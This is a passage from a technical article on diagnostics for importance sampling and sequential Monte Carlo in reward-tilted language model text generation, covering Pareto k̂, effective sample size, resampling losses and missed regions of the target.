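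To support the new rule, Vehtari and colleagues first simulated weights that follow a Pareto distribution exactly. They ran 10,000 repetitions at each setting, with k between 0.1 and 0.95, and measured how many draws the smoothed estimate needed to reach a fixed error. The results followed the formula closely, including below k = 0.5, where its derivation doesn't strictly apply. Above 0.7, the required number of draws became impractically large.

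A second set of simulations used an exponential target with mean 1 and six exponential proposals with smaller means, which give k from 0.23 to 0.9. Over 1,000 simulations per setting and between 100 and 100,000 draws, smoothed weights always gave a lower error than raw weights. They also gave a lower error than the older method of capping each weight at √N times the mean weight, except near k = 0.5 at intermediate sample sizes, where capping was slightly better. The standard errors of the smoothed estimates matched the actual errors up to about k = 0.7, while those of the capped estimates became too small above k = 0.5.

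The same paper also tests the diagnostic on real data, using models that predict the levels of 105 proteins in breast tumours. It reweights each fitted model to estimate what the prediction for one tumour would be if that tumour had been left out, then refits the model without the tumour to find the true answer. The standard errors were accurate when k̂ was below 0.7 but not when it was above. With normally distributed noise in the models, 352 of the left-out cases had k̂ above 0.7. There is less evidence from other groups, but *Importance Sampling Methods for Bayesian Inference with Partitioned Data* (Box, 2022) reports that ESS and k̂ together identified the situations where its own estimators performed badly. All of this work concerns continuous quantities, mostly the parameters of statistical models.

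### The tail shape of a reward tilt

When the base model is the proposal, the reward distribution and the tilt strength determine k. Suppose the upper tail of the reward falls exponentially, so that P(r(x) > t) ≈ C·exp(−λt) for large t.

1. The weight is w = exp(β·r), so w exceeds a value v exactly when r exceeds (log v)/β.
2. The probability of that is about C·exp(−λ(log v)/β) = C·v^(−λ/β).
3. A generalized Pareto tail falls like v^(−1/k). Matching the exponents gives k = β/λ.

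The moments are consistent with this, since the average of w^m involves the integral of exp((mβ − λ)t), which is finite only if m < λ/β. For m = 1 this requires β < λ; otherwise Z is infinite and there is no target distribution.

The table uses λ = 5 and assumes the rewards are exponentially distributed from zero upward, for which the true ESS fraction is (1 − 2k)/(1 − k)². The number of draws comes from the 10% rule.

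| β | k | True ESS fraction | Draws for about 10% error, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 94% | 18 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 56% | 46 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 100 |
| 3.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 2,200 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0 | 100,000 |
| 4.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 billion |

Doubling the tilt from 2 to 4 multiplies the required draws by about 2,000. The true ESS fraction reaches zero at β = 2.5, but the smoothed estimate still needs few draws there, so infinite variance alone is not a reason to abandon a run. Since k is proportional to β here, a pilot run can also be used to predict the tilt at which k becomes too large. If the pilot gives k̂ = 0.4 at β = 2, k should reach the limit of 0.7 near β = 3.5, provided the reward tail stays exponential.

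At β = 4 and 1,000 draws, the threshold u is about 6.6 and the weights add up to roughly 5,000. The largest raw weight has a median of about 340 across runs, but in one run in ten it exceeds 1,500, which puts roughly a quarter of the total weight on one text. If the fit recovers k = 0.8, smoothing reduces this weight to about 440. Smoothing makes results more stable from run to run, but k is still above the cut-off of 0.67, and the run is still 100 times too short by the 10% rule.

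A fine-tuned proposal can reduce k. Suppose that fine-tuning changes how often each reward level occurs but not the relative probabilities of texts with equal reward, and that rewards under the proposal are exponential with rate μ. The same derivation then gives k = 1 − (λ − β)/μ. For λ = 5 and β = 4, the base model has an average reward of 0.2 and k = 0.8, while the target has an average reward of 1. A proposal with an average reward of 0.5 (μ = 2) has k = 0.5, which reduces the draws needed from 100,000 to about 100. The exponential simulations described above are the same problem with the reward rescaled, so their results apply here.

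Real fine-tuning also changes the relative probabilities of equally rewarded texts, which can make the tail of the weights heavier again. Yao and colleagues note that minimizing the reverse KL, as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty does, tends to produce proposals with lighter tails than the target. Texts that such a proposal samples too rarely get the largest weights. The formula for k doesn't account for this effect, so k for a fine-tuned proposal has to be estimated by fitting its own weights.

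### Bounded rewards

The true k is at most 0 for a text sampler with a length limit and a proposal that can generate every text in the target. Such a sampler has only finitely many possible texts, so the weights are bounded, all their moments (including the variance) are finite, and the error eventually shrinks like 1/√N. The bound is much tighter when a sigmoid squashes the reward into [0, 1] and the base model is the proposal, because the weights then lie between 1 and exp(β).

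A run may be far too short for a bound on the weights to matter. Take λ = 5 and β = 4 again, but clip every reward at 4, so that no weight exceeds exp(16), or about 8.9 million. Only one base-model text in 485 million reaches the clip. The highest reward in a run of 10,000 draws is typically about 1.84, and about 15% of the target's probability lies above that. A tail fit to such a run would still give a k̂ near 0.8, because the run almost never includes a clipped reward. The variance is now finite, but 1 + χ² is about 18,000, so the ESS formula gives less than one effective draw. Halving the 15% that the run misses takes about 20 times as many draws.

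Vehtari and colleagues found the same behaviour in a test with 10,000 draws, a normal target and a Student-t proposal, whose heavier tails guarantee bounded weights. They raised the number of dimensions from 1 to 1,024. By 128 dimensions, only a few draws had weights noticeably above zero. At 512, the error shrank at about N^(−1/4), so halving it would take sixteen times as many draws. The largest possible weight in 1,024 dimensions was about 2·10^77, far beyond anything in the sample. The fitted k̂ rose past 0.7 and eventually past 1, although the true k was negative throughout. Long texts have a similar problem when the proposal is a fine-tuned model, because the log weight sums one log-probability difference per token.

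The value of k̂ therefore describes the weights at the scale the run has reached, and it can change as N grows. In a one-dimensional example with bounded weights, k̂ was 0.64 at 100 draws and −0.28 at 100,000, where the draws had come close to the largest possible weight. For normally distributed rewards, the true k is 0 at any tilt strength, since a lognormal weight has all its moments. But at 1,000 draws and βs = 3, the local shape of the tail falls from about 1.4 at the threshold to 0.8 near the largest draw, so k̂ would be well over the cut-off. At βs = 1 the corresponding values are 0.3 and 0.2. In both cases k̂ is informative about a run of 1,000 draws, since normally distributed rewards need about 36,000 draws at βs = 3 and about 12 at βs = 1.

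The opposite error, where the tail looks thin in the sample but is actually thick, is more dangerous. Vehtari and colleagues acknowledge that one can construct such cases, citing a discrete example from Chatterjee and Diaconis, but they report seeing none in their own simulations and applications except at very small sample sizes. Region C in the three-region example is such a case. Its weight of 240,000 does not lie on any smooth continuation of the weights of 1 and 3, so no curve fitted to those could predict it.

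### Too few draws and tied weights

Text samplers often produce only a few draws per prompt, because each draw is a full generation. At 4 draws, M is zero and there are no tail weights to fit. At 16, M is 3, and the pull toward 0.5 outweighs the data. The cut-off is then 0.17, and k̂ can fall below it only if the fit to those three weights gives k below −0.93. The diagnostic will therefore warn about almost any run of 16 draws. The warning is fair for a run that short, but it gives little information about the proposal. At 64 draws, M is 12 and the cut-off is 0.45.

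Larger runs also leave k̂ uncertain. The standard large-sample approximation to its standard error is (1 + k)/√M, which at k = 0.7 gives 0.38 with 100 draws, 0.18 with 1,000 and 0.10 with 10,000. By the same approximation, a run of 1,000 draws with a true shape of 0.8 would give k̂ below the 0.67 cut-off about a quarter of the time. Even 10,000 draws from each of two proposals are too few to reliably separate k̂ = 0.55 from k̂ = 0.65, because the difference has a standard error of about 0.13. Reducing that to 0.05 would take more than 400,000 draws from each.

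If the base model is the proposal and the reward tail looks exponential, the Hill estimator gives a less noisy estimate of k. It is β times the average amount by which the M highest rewards exceed the (M+1)th highest. Its standard error is about k/√M, or 0.16 at k = 0.7 and M = 20. An offset in the reward cancels out, so a user can average the estimate over many prompts if there is reason to think that their reward tails have the same λ. The gain in precision depends entirely on the exponential assumption, which a bounded or lumpy reward violates. Pooling the raw weights of different prompts into one tail fit is not a substitute, because the prompt with the largest Z may supply the whole tail.

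Tied weights are a separate problem, because the theory behind the fit assumes that the weights have a continuous distribution. A convergence proof for smoothing requires this explicitly. Long texts scored by a real-valued reward model come close enough, but pass/fail checkers and ratings from 1 to 5 produce only one distinct weight per reward level when the base model is the proposal. Short answers also cause ties, because the same string appears many times in the run with the same weight each time. Repeated strings from independent draws should stay in the list, since removing them would distort the estimated averages.

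The typical run of the three-region example has 900 weights of 1 and 100 weights of 3. All 94 weights in its tail equal 3, and so does the threshold, so every excess is zero and there is nothing to fit. Software may then return a missing value. In a little over a quarter of runs, fewer than 95 draws come from B, and the tail contains a mixture of ones and threes. The fitting routine may return a number for such a tail, but it would be meaningless. In the one run in a hundred with a C answer, the tail usually consists of 93 threes and a single 240,000, which no generalized Pareto distribution describes. The largest weight's share of the total, 99.5%, is a much clearer warning in that case.

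Before reporting k̂, a user should therefore count the distinct values among the M largest weights. If there are only a handful, listing each reward level with its number of draws and its share of the total weight is more informative than k̂. Suppose ratings run from 1 to 5, β is 2 and 1% of base-model answers earn a 5. A run of 1,000 draws then has about ten such answers, and the estimated contribution of that level to Z has a relative standard error of about a third. This calculation needs no tail fit, but it gives no estimate for a level with no draws.

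### Weights alone or weights times the averaged quantity

The k̂ computed from the weights alone describes the reliability of Ẑ. A weighted average of h(x) has Σ w·h in its numerator, and the tail of w·h can be heavier than the tail of w. Vehtari and colleagues therefore compute a second value, k̂_h, from the products w·h. Since h may be negative, they fit both the largest and the smallest products and keep the larger shape estimate. The average is a ratio of two sums, so the larger of k̂ and k̂_h determines how reliable it is. Vehtari and colleagues advise applying step 5 only to the weights, because smoothing the products separately adds bias.

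When h is the indicator of a region, the products are the weights inside the region and zeros elsewhere, so their true tail can't be heavier than that of the weights. It may be much lighter, for example if the region contains only texts with moderate rewards. But the estimated share also depends on Ẑ, so the k̂ of all the weights still matters.

The average reward under the target is the more common case in practice, and it is less favourable. In the exponential simulations, the variable itself is the reward, up to a rescaling, so the results for its mean apply directly. At β/λ = 2/3 and 100,000 draws, k̂ averaged 0.67 for the weights alone, 0.79 for the mean and 0.93 for the mean square. In a single run, k̂ can therefore be acceptable for Z but above the 0.7 limit for the average reward. The true tail index is the same in all three cases, because multiplying a weight by its logarithm, or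 by the square of that logarithm, does not change the tail's power-law exponent. But at any practical sample size, the products behave as if their tails were heavier. The same applies to an estimate of the forward KL, which is a weighted average of log w.

Existing packages can do most of these calculations. Stan's *pareto diagnostics*, a guide to an R package for analysing Monte Carlo draws, lists functions that return k̂, its cut-off, the minimum sample size and the expected convergence rate for any estimated average. The user has to supply both the weights and the products w·h separately for each prompt.

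## Monitoring a particle sampler while it writes

The diagnostics so far treat a run as a list of finished texts, each drawn independently and given one weight. A particle sampler copies and deletes partial texts as it writes them, and resets their weights each time. Its ESS is therefore a series of values, and the last one reflects only the text written since the last reset.

### How the weights build up

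The score that a particle sampler gives to each prefix, its *twist function* ψ, is a guess at the average of exp(β·r) over the prefix's possible endings. Written out, the factor by which each new token multiplies a particle's weight, the *incremental weight*, is

[p0(token | prefix) / q(token | prefix)] × [ψ(prefix + token) / ψ(prefix)].

At the end of the text, exp(β·r) takes the place of ψ. What a fall in ESS means depends on the proposal.

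With the base model as the proposal, the first factor is 1, so the weights change only when the guesses change. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues, 2026) uses this proposal to make small models write sentences with a chosen grammatical construction.

*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) uses a proposal that blocks every token that would break a grammar and rescales the rest. The first factor is then the total base-model probability of the allowed tokens. If that total is 0.2, the particle's weight drops to a fifth. A falling ESS here can mean that some particles have reached points where the grammar rules out most of what the model would normally write. McCurdy and colleagues use the same software, GenLM Control.

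*Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo et al., 2026) samples from p0(x)^α, normalized over whole texts. With the paper's setting of α = 4, this is a reward tilt in which the reward is log p0(x) and β is 3. The proposal samples at temperature 1/α, which raises each next-token probability to the power α and rescales. The incremental weight is the sum of p0(v | prefix)^α over all tokens v. It depends on the prefix but not on the token drawn, and the paper proves that no other proposal that depends only on the prefix has this property. A token therefore affects the weights only from the next step onward, and ESS after the first token is always at its maximum. Later differences in the weights come from how concentrated the model's next-token predictions are along each text.

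### What the twist does to the reading

The best twist is one whose estimates are exact. If the proposal multiplies each token's base probability by this twist of the resulting prefix and rescales, every incremental weight is 1 and ESS stays at K, the number of particles. But if the twist is the same for every prefix and the proposal is the base model, the incremental weights are also 1 and ESS stays at K until the last token, when the reward arrives and ESS falls to its importance-sampling value. A steady ESS during writing can therefore mean that the sampler is perfect or that it has not yet used the reward.

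Practical twists lie between these extremes. Zhao and colleagues train an additional network to supply them. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues estimate them by sampling two continuations of a prefix. Loula and colleagues write them as programs, one of which runs a partial Python script on a test case and checks for errors. The programs of McCurdy and colleagues take even less computation. When the goal is a sentence with "enjoy" followed by an -ing form, the prefix score can be a penalty that shrinks once "enjoy" appears, and a full parse checks the finished sentence.

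In the three-region example, suppose 1,000 particles start from the base model and the sampler resamples when ESS falls below 500. After the first token, about 100 particles have the opening that B and C share. The correct twist is 1 for the other opening and 27 for this one, but estimating the latter from two sampled continuations would almost always give 3. For each twist, the table shows a typical run, in which no particle continues into C.

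| Point in the run | ESS, twist of 27 | Running Ẑ | ESS, twist of 3 | Running Ẑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first token | 176 | 3.6 | 800 | 1.2 |
| After the resampling check | 1,000 | 3.6 | 800 | 1.2 |
| After B and C diverge | 429 | 1.2 | 800 | 1.2 |
| At the end | 1,000 | 1.2 | 800 | 1.2 |

The correct twist produces worse ESS readings than the twist of 3, because ESS during writing compares the particles with the target as the twist currently describes it, and that target is easier to match when the twist leaves out region C. With the twist of 3, the run never resamples and nothing in it looks unusual. With the correct twist, the running estimate of Z falls by a factor of three where B and C diverge. An accurate twist should keep that estimate close to Z throughout, so a large fall means either that the twist was too high for some prefixes or that the particles did not find the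 endings that justified it. The final ESS of 1,000 does not reveal either problem.

Even with the correct twist, a sampler that uses it only for weighting rarely reaches region C. After the first resampling, about 750 particles have the shared opening, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of continuing into C, so about 7% of runs contain a C answer. Without any twist, 1% of runs do. If the proposal also used the twist, eight in nine of those 750 particles would continue into C.

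A twist of zero permanently deletes a particle. Xefteri and colleagues state that this is safe only when no completion of the prefix has nonzero probability under the target. A vocabulary whitelist meets this condition, since a forbidden word stays in the text. A check for "enjoy" that returned zero until the word appeared would violate it, because the word could still appear later.

### Resampling and the reset

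*Multinomial resampling*, which Loula and colleagues use, draws K parents independently, with probabilities proportional to the weights. *Systematic resampling*, which Azizi and colleagues use, scales the weights to sum to K and lays them end to end on a line. It then picks one random offset between 0 and 1 and takes the particles found at that point and at every whole step after it. If a particle's expected number of copies is 2.3, systematic resampling gives it two or three, whereas multinomial resampling could give it none or six.

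After resampling, the sampler gives all the copies the same weight, so ESS returns to K. Loula et al. and Xefteri et al. set this weight to the average of the old ones, which keeps Ẑ unbiased. Azizi et al. set it to 1. The choice doesn't affect ESS, but a sampler that resets weights to 1 must store the average weight before each resampling to compute Ẑ.

Resampling resets the weights, so the final ESS covers only the steps since the last resampling. It is more useful to record the ESS just before each resampling, along with the position in the text. These values can fall well below the resampling threshold if the sampler checks the ESS only occasionally. Power-SMC, for example, uses 64 particles, checks every 64 tokens, and resamples when the ESS is below 32, but its average ESS when it resamples is 18.3.

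### ESS in published text samplers

*Self-Rewarding Sequential Monte Carlo for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies resampling to masked diffusion models, which start from a fully masked text and fill in the tokens over several passes. Each particle's weight is the product of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it accepted. The table compares the paper's settings with those of the other samplers. Its last column gives the chance that the same number of exact, independent samples from the target would all miss a region that holds 10% of the target's probability.

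| Sampler | Particles | Resampling rule | Perfect draws miss a 10% region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 4 | ESS below K/2, checked once per block | 66% |
| Loula and colleagues | 10 | ESS below a threshold such as K/3 | 35% |
| Markovic-Voronov and colleagues | 16 | ESS below a set threshold, checked every 64 or 512 tokens | 19% |
| Azizi and colleagues | 64 | ESS below K/2, checked every 64 tokens | 0.1% |

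Luo and colleagues report final ESS values of 2.65, 2.79, 3.05 and 3.52 on four benchmarks of mathematics and code. Because these are well above 1, they conclude that the particles keep a reasonable level of diversity and do not collapse onto a single dominant one. The values are weak evidence for that, because the sampler resamples whenever a check finds an ESS below 2, which resets it to 4. This rule by itself would produce an average final ESS of roughly 2 to 4. Four copies of one text would also have an ESS of 4. Even four perfect draws would miss a region with 10% of the probability about two times in three, so no ESS value with four particles is strong evidence of coverage.

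Azizi and colleagues give the most detailed record. They vary the resampling threshold on 500 mathematics problems, with 64 particles and a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Resample when ESS is below | Mean ESS when resampling | Distinct parents | Resamplings per text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never resample | – | – | 0 | 72.6% |
| 16 particles | 10.7 | 8 | 3.5 | 74.6% |
| 32 particles | 18.3 | 13 | 7.0 | 76.2% |
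| 48 particles | 24.9 | 18 | 12.0 | 75.6% |
| Resample at every check | 45.0 | 22 | 19.5 | 75.2% |

The highest ESS does not go with the highest accuracy, and the same is true in a second experiment that raises α gradually from 1 to 4 over the first tokens of the text. Without this ramp, ESS at the first check is 14.5 and accuracy is 74.0%. A 100-token ramp gives 27.5 and 76.2%, and a 400-token ramp gives 48.0 and 75.4%. With the longest ramp, α is only about 1.5 at the first check, so the particles are close to a target that is itself close to the base model. Comparing the samplers by ESS at that point would mean comparing distances to different targets.

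The paper reports 13 distinct parents at an ESS of 18.3 and 22 at an ESS of 45, both lower than they should be. Systematic resampling keeps, on average, at least as many distinct parents as the ESS when the ESS is at most K/2, and it should keep at least 40 at an ESS of 45 out of 64. Either the ESS and distinct-parent columns average over different sets of events, or the parent counts span more than one resampling. The trend across the rows is still informative, but the counts can't be used as a benchmark for other samplers.

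Accuracy does not directly measure how well the particles represent the target. Power-SMC returns one text per run, drawn in proportion to the final weights, while Luo and colleagues and McCurdy and colleagues return the particle with the largest weight. That rule does not sample from the target even if the particles represent it perfectly, so for these two systems ESS describes the candidates and not the distribution of texts that users receive.

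### Losing a region to early scores

Resampling can remove answers whose reward comes late. Suppose an answer's first half earns a low prefix score, and its high reward depends on the second half. Resampling between the two halves will delete most such prefixes. Most runs will keep none of them, but Ẑ remains unbiased because, in the rare runs where one survives, its weight later rises by the factor that the low score had removed.

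ESS changes little when a prefix score cuts the weights of a region that few particles occupy. If 100 of 1,000 particles share the B/C opening and a prefix score cuts their weights by a factor of 100, while the other 900 keep equal weights, ESS is 902. Even a score of zero would leave it at 900, far above any usual threshold. If the weights of the other particles later spread out enough to trigger a resampling, the expected number of copies from the whole group is about one, and multinomial resampling removes the group entirely about a third of the time. In the log, this will look like an ordinary resampling caused by the spread in the other particles' weights.

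Three of the text samplers provide evidence that early scores are unreliable. Luo and colleagues followed 640 blocks of text on each of four benchmarks and found that in 24% to 31% of cases, the particle leading at the end of a block had not been leading at its start. A rule that kept only the early leader would have deleted the eventual leader in each of those cases. Azizi and colleagues similarly attribute their one-point loss of accuracy under constant resampling to unconventional lines of reasoning disappearing before they can prove useful. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the experiment measured only accuracy, ESS and parent counts.

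Markovic-Voronov and colleagues tested a sampler with prefix-only scores on 82 programming tasks. It reached 73% accuracy and did not improve between 16 and 128 particles. Their full method, which adds sampled continuations and reworks some low-reward duplicates, kept improving and reached 94%. They describe the plateau as consistent with diminishing returns from independent sampling. In a separate comparison of the two samplers across their benchmarks, they argue that prefix scores often lead particles into local optima. Because the full method differs from the baseline in two ways, neither comparison isolates the effect of the scores. The plateau shows only that extra particles did not make up for what the prefix-only sampler lacked.

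Texts of different lengths raise a related problem in Power-SMC. A finished text keeps its weight, while an unfinished text's weight can only fall or stay level as tokens are added. At a resampling step, the unfinished text's weight does not yet include any reductions from its remaining tokens, so it is too high relative to a finished text's. A region of short answers can lose particles for this reason alone. Loula and colleagues reduce a different mismatch between particles by letting each one write a full line of Python between steps, so that programs are scored at equivalent points.

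### Losing a region to chance

Resampling can also remove all particles from a region even when every score is right. Suppose 16 equally weighted particles start with eight in each of two regions that have equal target shares. After 50 rounds of multinomial resampling, the probability that both regions still contain particles is at most about 17%, although ESS is 16 before and after every round.

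1. At the start, s(1 − s) is 1/4.
2. One round draws the new count from a binomial distribution with 16 trials and success probability s. This multiplies the expected value of s(1 − s) by 15/16.
3. After 50 rounds the expected value is (1/4) × (15/16)^50, or about 0.0099.
4. If both regions survive, each has at least one particle, so s(1 − s) is at least (1/16) × (15/16), or about 0.0586.
5. The probability that both survive is therefore at most 0.0099/0.0586, or about 17%.

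The bound is loose, since the actual probability is about 6%. The chance of losing a region depends on the ratio of rounds to particles. Both regions would survive 50 rounds in about two thirds of runs with 64 particles, and in about 97% with 160. A sampler that resampled after every token would reach 50 rounds within a short paragraph.

Systematic and ESS-triggered resampling both avoid this failure when the weights are exactly equal. Systematic resampling then copies each particle once, and a sampler that waits for ESS to fall below a threshold never resamples. With unequal weights, both rules generally make chance losses rarer but do not eliminate them. Under systematic resampling, a particle entitled to half a copy disappears half the time. If a region consists of two such particles, they can be placed on the line of weights so that the random offset selects both or neither, and the region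 then disappears half the time although it is entitled to one full copy. Sorting the particles by region before laying out the weights prevents this, because each region then occupies one continuous stretch of the line, and any region entitled to at least one copy keeps at least one. This works only for regions that a user can already recognize in a partial text.

Chance losses do not favour either region. In the example, each region ends up with all 16 particles in about half of the runs, and its average share over many runs stays at 50%. Taking one text from each of many independent runs therefore still gives roughly equal numbers from the two regions, but taking all 16 texts from one run usually gives texts from only one region, even though the ESS indicates 16 good draws.

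### Readings that survive the reset

Three records can show what the ESS series hides. Two cost almost nothing to keep, and one multiplies the compute.

**Ancestors.** The number of distinct parents at each resampling is easy to log, but it doesn't show how losses accumulate. In the 16-particle example, it stays at about 10 throughout the 50 rounds. The number of *founders* does show the accumulated loss. Each particle gets a label just before the first resampling, every copy inherits its parent's label, and the number of founders is the number of distinct labels that remain. With equal weights and multinomial resampling, K particles take about 2K rounds on average to all descend from a single founder, or about 30 rounds with 16 particles. The literature on particle filters, which use the same algorithm to track hidden quantities such as a vehicle's position from noisy measurements, calls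 this *path degeneracy*. In a text sampler, it means that all the final texts share an opening, so no particles remain in regions that require a different one.

The ESS series can also be used to forecast roughly how often the final particles have different founders. After one multinomial resampling, two particles have the same parent with probability 1/ESS, where ESS is the value just before the resampling. For seven resamplings at an ESS of 18.3, the average for Power-SMC at the usual threshold, the chance that two final particles have different founders is about (1 − 1/18.3)^7, or 67%. This is about the same as for two draws from three equally large families. Systematic resampling raises the equivalent number of families to about four, which is still small compared with 64 particles. The founder count is more informative alongside region labels for the final texts, because two founders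 may have written the same opening and one founder's descendants may later diverge into several regions.

Repeating the whole sampler independently with new random numbers shows how much Ẑ varies between runs, including the variation that resampling adds. When pooling the runs, the user should weight each run's estimated region shares by its Ẑ. Applying the ESS formula to the Ẑ values then gives the approximate effective number of runs in the pooled result. The runs must not exchange particles, or they are no longer independent.

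The spread of Ẑ across runs is not enough on its own to detect a lost region. In the 16-particle example, every run gives the same Ẑ because all the weights are equal, yet half of the runs that lose a region end in one region and half in the other. Comparing region shares across ten runs would reveal the loss almost every time. One run of 160 particles would use the same compute and usually keep both regions, but it would give no such comparison, so a user who wants both benefits needs more compute. If every run misses the same region, as most runs miss C in the three-region example, comparing Ẑ and region shares across runs will not reveal it.

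Loula and colleagues run each sampler 100 times on one problem in each of four domains to estimate log Z minus the reverse KL from the target to the sampler's output, which lets them rank methods without knowing Z. Resampling raised this figure significantly in two domains and made no significant difference in the other two. The figure is a lenient test for missed regions, since a sampler that reproduced one third of the target exactly and missed the rest would lose only log 3, about 1.1 nats. Measuring the absolute distance to the target would require a separate estimate of log Z or a bound on it, which exact target samples can supply.

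Founder labels also allow an error estimate from a single run. The usual standard error for a weighted average ĥ of h is the square root of Σ v²(h − ĥ)², where v are the normalized weights. This formula treats related texts as independent. The ancestry-based version adds up v(h − ĥ) within each founder's family, then squares the family totals, sums them and takes the square root.

Suppose 16 equally weighted texts descend from two founders, eight from each, and the two families lie in different regions. The estimated share of each region is 50%. The usual standard error is 12.5 percentage points, and the ancestry-based one is 35. The ancestry-based error is more realistic because the run effectively contains two draws.

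A similar formula covers Ẑ. With m resamplings, and F the sum of the squares of the families' shares of the final weight,

relative variance of Ẑ ≈ 1 − (K/(K − 1))^(m+1) × (1 − F).

Two particles from different families evolve independently, so products of their weights give an unbiased estimate of Z² after correcting for how often such pairs occur. On average, Ẑ² exceeds Z² by the variance of Ẑ, so the formula uses the difference between Ẑ² and this estimate to measure the variance. Without resampling, every text is its own family, F is 1/ESS, and the formula reduces to (K/ESS − 1)/(K − 1), the relative variance of the mean of K independent weights. The formula therefore extends the ESS calculation to the whole run.

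Both ancestry formulas need several surviving families. When only one is left, the formula for Ẑ always returns 1, and the standard error for an average is always zero, however large the true error is. The correction factor for Ẑ grows quickly when resamplings outnumber particles. It is 1.13 for 64 particles and 7 resamplings, but 27 for 16 particles and 50 resamplings, where a single run's estimate can be strongly negative or close to 1 by chance. The formula for Ẑ is correct on average only for multinomial resampling at steps fixed in advance. With systematic resampling, families merge more slowly than the formula assumes, and the estimate tends to be too low. Users of Power-SMC or a similar sampler should treat the estimate as a rough figure and check it at least once against the spread over independent runs.

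## Why the diagnostics stay healthy when a region is missed

Founder counts and ancestry-based errors can show that a particle sampler has lost a region, but only if some particle once occupied it. If no draw ever enters a region, the weights contain no information about it, so every diagnostic computed from them applies to a smaller, easier target that excludes the region.

### A failed run with good readings

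In the three-region example, 99% of runs of 1,000 base-model draws miss region C. A typical run has an ESS of about 800, or 80% of the draws, and a Ẑ of 1.2, but the true ESS fraction is 0.002% and the true Z is 3.6.

The usual error estimate does not reveal the missed region. The weights in the run have a standard deviation of 0.6, so the standard error of Ẑ is 0.6/√1,000, or 0.019. The true Z is 126 standard errors above the estimate.

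Chance variation in how the draws split between A and B can't produce a warning either. If a share b of the draws comes from B and the rest from A, the ESS fraction is (1 + 2b)²/(1 + 8b), which has a minimum of 75% at b = 1/4.

A single C answer reduces the ESS from about 800 to about 1. A user who takes this for a bad run and reruns the sampler until the ESS looks normal will always end up with a run that missed C. Deleting the C answer as an outlier has the same effect.

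Until the first C answer is drawn, a longer run makes the misleading diagnostics look even better. The last column of the table assumes one C answer in the first three rows and ten in the fourth.

| Draws | Chance of no C answer | ESS and Ẑ without C | ESS and Ẑ with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | 800 and 1.2 | 1.01 and 241 |
| 10,000 | 90% | 8,000 and 1.2 | 1.10 and 25 |
| 100,000 | 37% | 80,000 and 1.2 | 2.25 and 3.6 |
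| 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 800,000 and 1.2 | 22.5 and 3.6 |

At 100,000 draws, more than a third of runs still contain no C answer, yet they have an ESS of 80,000 and a Ẑ stable to two decimal places. The runs that contain a C answer have far worse diagnostics, but their estimates are much better.

### Why the KL rule gives 1,200 draws

The KL sample-size rule gives about 1,200 draws in this example, but it takes 100,000 draws on average to get the first C answer, and 300,000 to have a 95% chance of getting at least one. About 10 million draws would produce 100 C answers, enough to estimate C's contribution to Z to within about 10%.

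The rule fails because log W is far from its average of 7.07 on every region. The theorem of Chatterjee and Diaconis gives the required number of draws only to within about one standard deviation of log W in the exponent, and that standard deviation is 5.7 under the target. The margin would be relatively small in a problem with a forward KL in the hundreds and a standard deviation of 10, but here it runs from 4 draws to 360,000.

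Long texts can have the same problem. Their log weights may cluster within each region, but the clusters of different regions can be far apart.

Small regions also have little effect on the forward KL. A region with target share s and proposal probability ε contributes s·log(s/ε) to it, which multiplies exp(forward KL) by (s/ε)^s. If a region holds 10% of the target but the proposal reaches it only once in 100,000 draws, this factor is 2.5, so a user who followed the KL rule would make the run only 2.5 times as long to cover it.

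A run is unlikely to contain the texts with the largest weights, which are the ones that would most change the ESS. Let W = σ/q. Each text with W above c has a proposal probability below σ(x)/c, so together these texts have a proposal probability below 1/c. A run of n draws therefore contains at least one of them with probability at most n/c. For any target, fewer than 1% of runs of 1,000 draws contain a text with W above 100,000.

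Chatterjee and Diaconis use the same argument for normalized weights. A run far shorter than exp(forward KL) will almost always give the low-weight texts an estimated share of exactly 100%, whatever their true share. This half of their theorem needs no concentration condition.

### Constant weights on part of the target

A proposal can also reproduce part of the target perfectly and omit the rest. Suppose that S is a set of regions with total target probability ω, and that the proposal equals the target restricted to S, so q(x) = σ(x)/ω for every text in S and 0 elsewhere. Then every weight is

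w(x) = Z·σ(x)/q(x) = Z·ω.

Proposition 1 of Xu covers a sampler that draws exactly from the target restricted to a region with target probability ω. The weights are all equal, so the weight variance is zero and the ESS equals the number of draws at every sample size. The Pareto fit has no tail to fit, and Ẑ equals Z·ω exactly. Only Ẑ depends on ω, and a user who doesn't know Z can't recover ω from it.

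In the three-region example, the proposal that splits its output 75 to 25 between A and B gives every text a weight of 1.2, so its ESS is 1,000 out of 1,000 even though it misses two thirds of the target.

Xu's Proposition 2 covers proposals that are only approximately right on S. If q is within a factor of e^δ of the restricted target on every text in S, the true ESS fraction is at least e^(−4δ). This bound is loose. The weights in any run differ by at most a factor of e^(2δ), so Kantorovich's inequality gives an ESS fraction of at least 1/cosh²δ in every run. At δ = 0.1, this guarantees 99%, while Xu's bound guarantees 67%. Neither bound depends on how much of the target q misses. Even if q is off by up to a factor of e on texts in S, the ESS fraction is at least 42%.

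Xu checked the effect numerically on a target made of eight well-separated bell-shaped components in 16 dimensions. A sampler that reproduced one component and missed the other 87% of the target's probability had ESS fractions of 0.979, 0.987 and 0.996 in three runs. The weights weren't perfectly constant because the components overlap very slightly.

The sampler in that test was built to fail, but trained samplers behaved almost the same way. Xu trained normalizing flows, neural networks that turn random noise into samples with a computable probability, by minimizing the reverse KL. Flows that reached two of the eight components had ESS fractions of 0.907, 0.927 and 0.965, yet missed 78% to 87% of the target.

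These targets are continuous, and Xu ran no experiment on text. The proofs of both propositions apply to text unchanged, since they need only a set S and a ratio of probabilities. *MDNS* (2025), a paper on samplers for discrete states, gives the smallest possible example, in which the target is uniform on two points, the sampler always returns the first one, and the ESS fraction is 1. The paper adds that ESS estimates 1/(1 + χ²) only when the sampler can produce everything in the target. *Analytic Bijections for Smooth and Interpretable Normalizing Flows* (2026) similarly warns, about its own ESS figures, that ESS on a trained model's samples is insensitive to missing modes. None of these results shows how often trained text samplers fail in this way.

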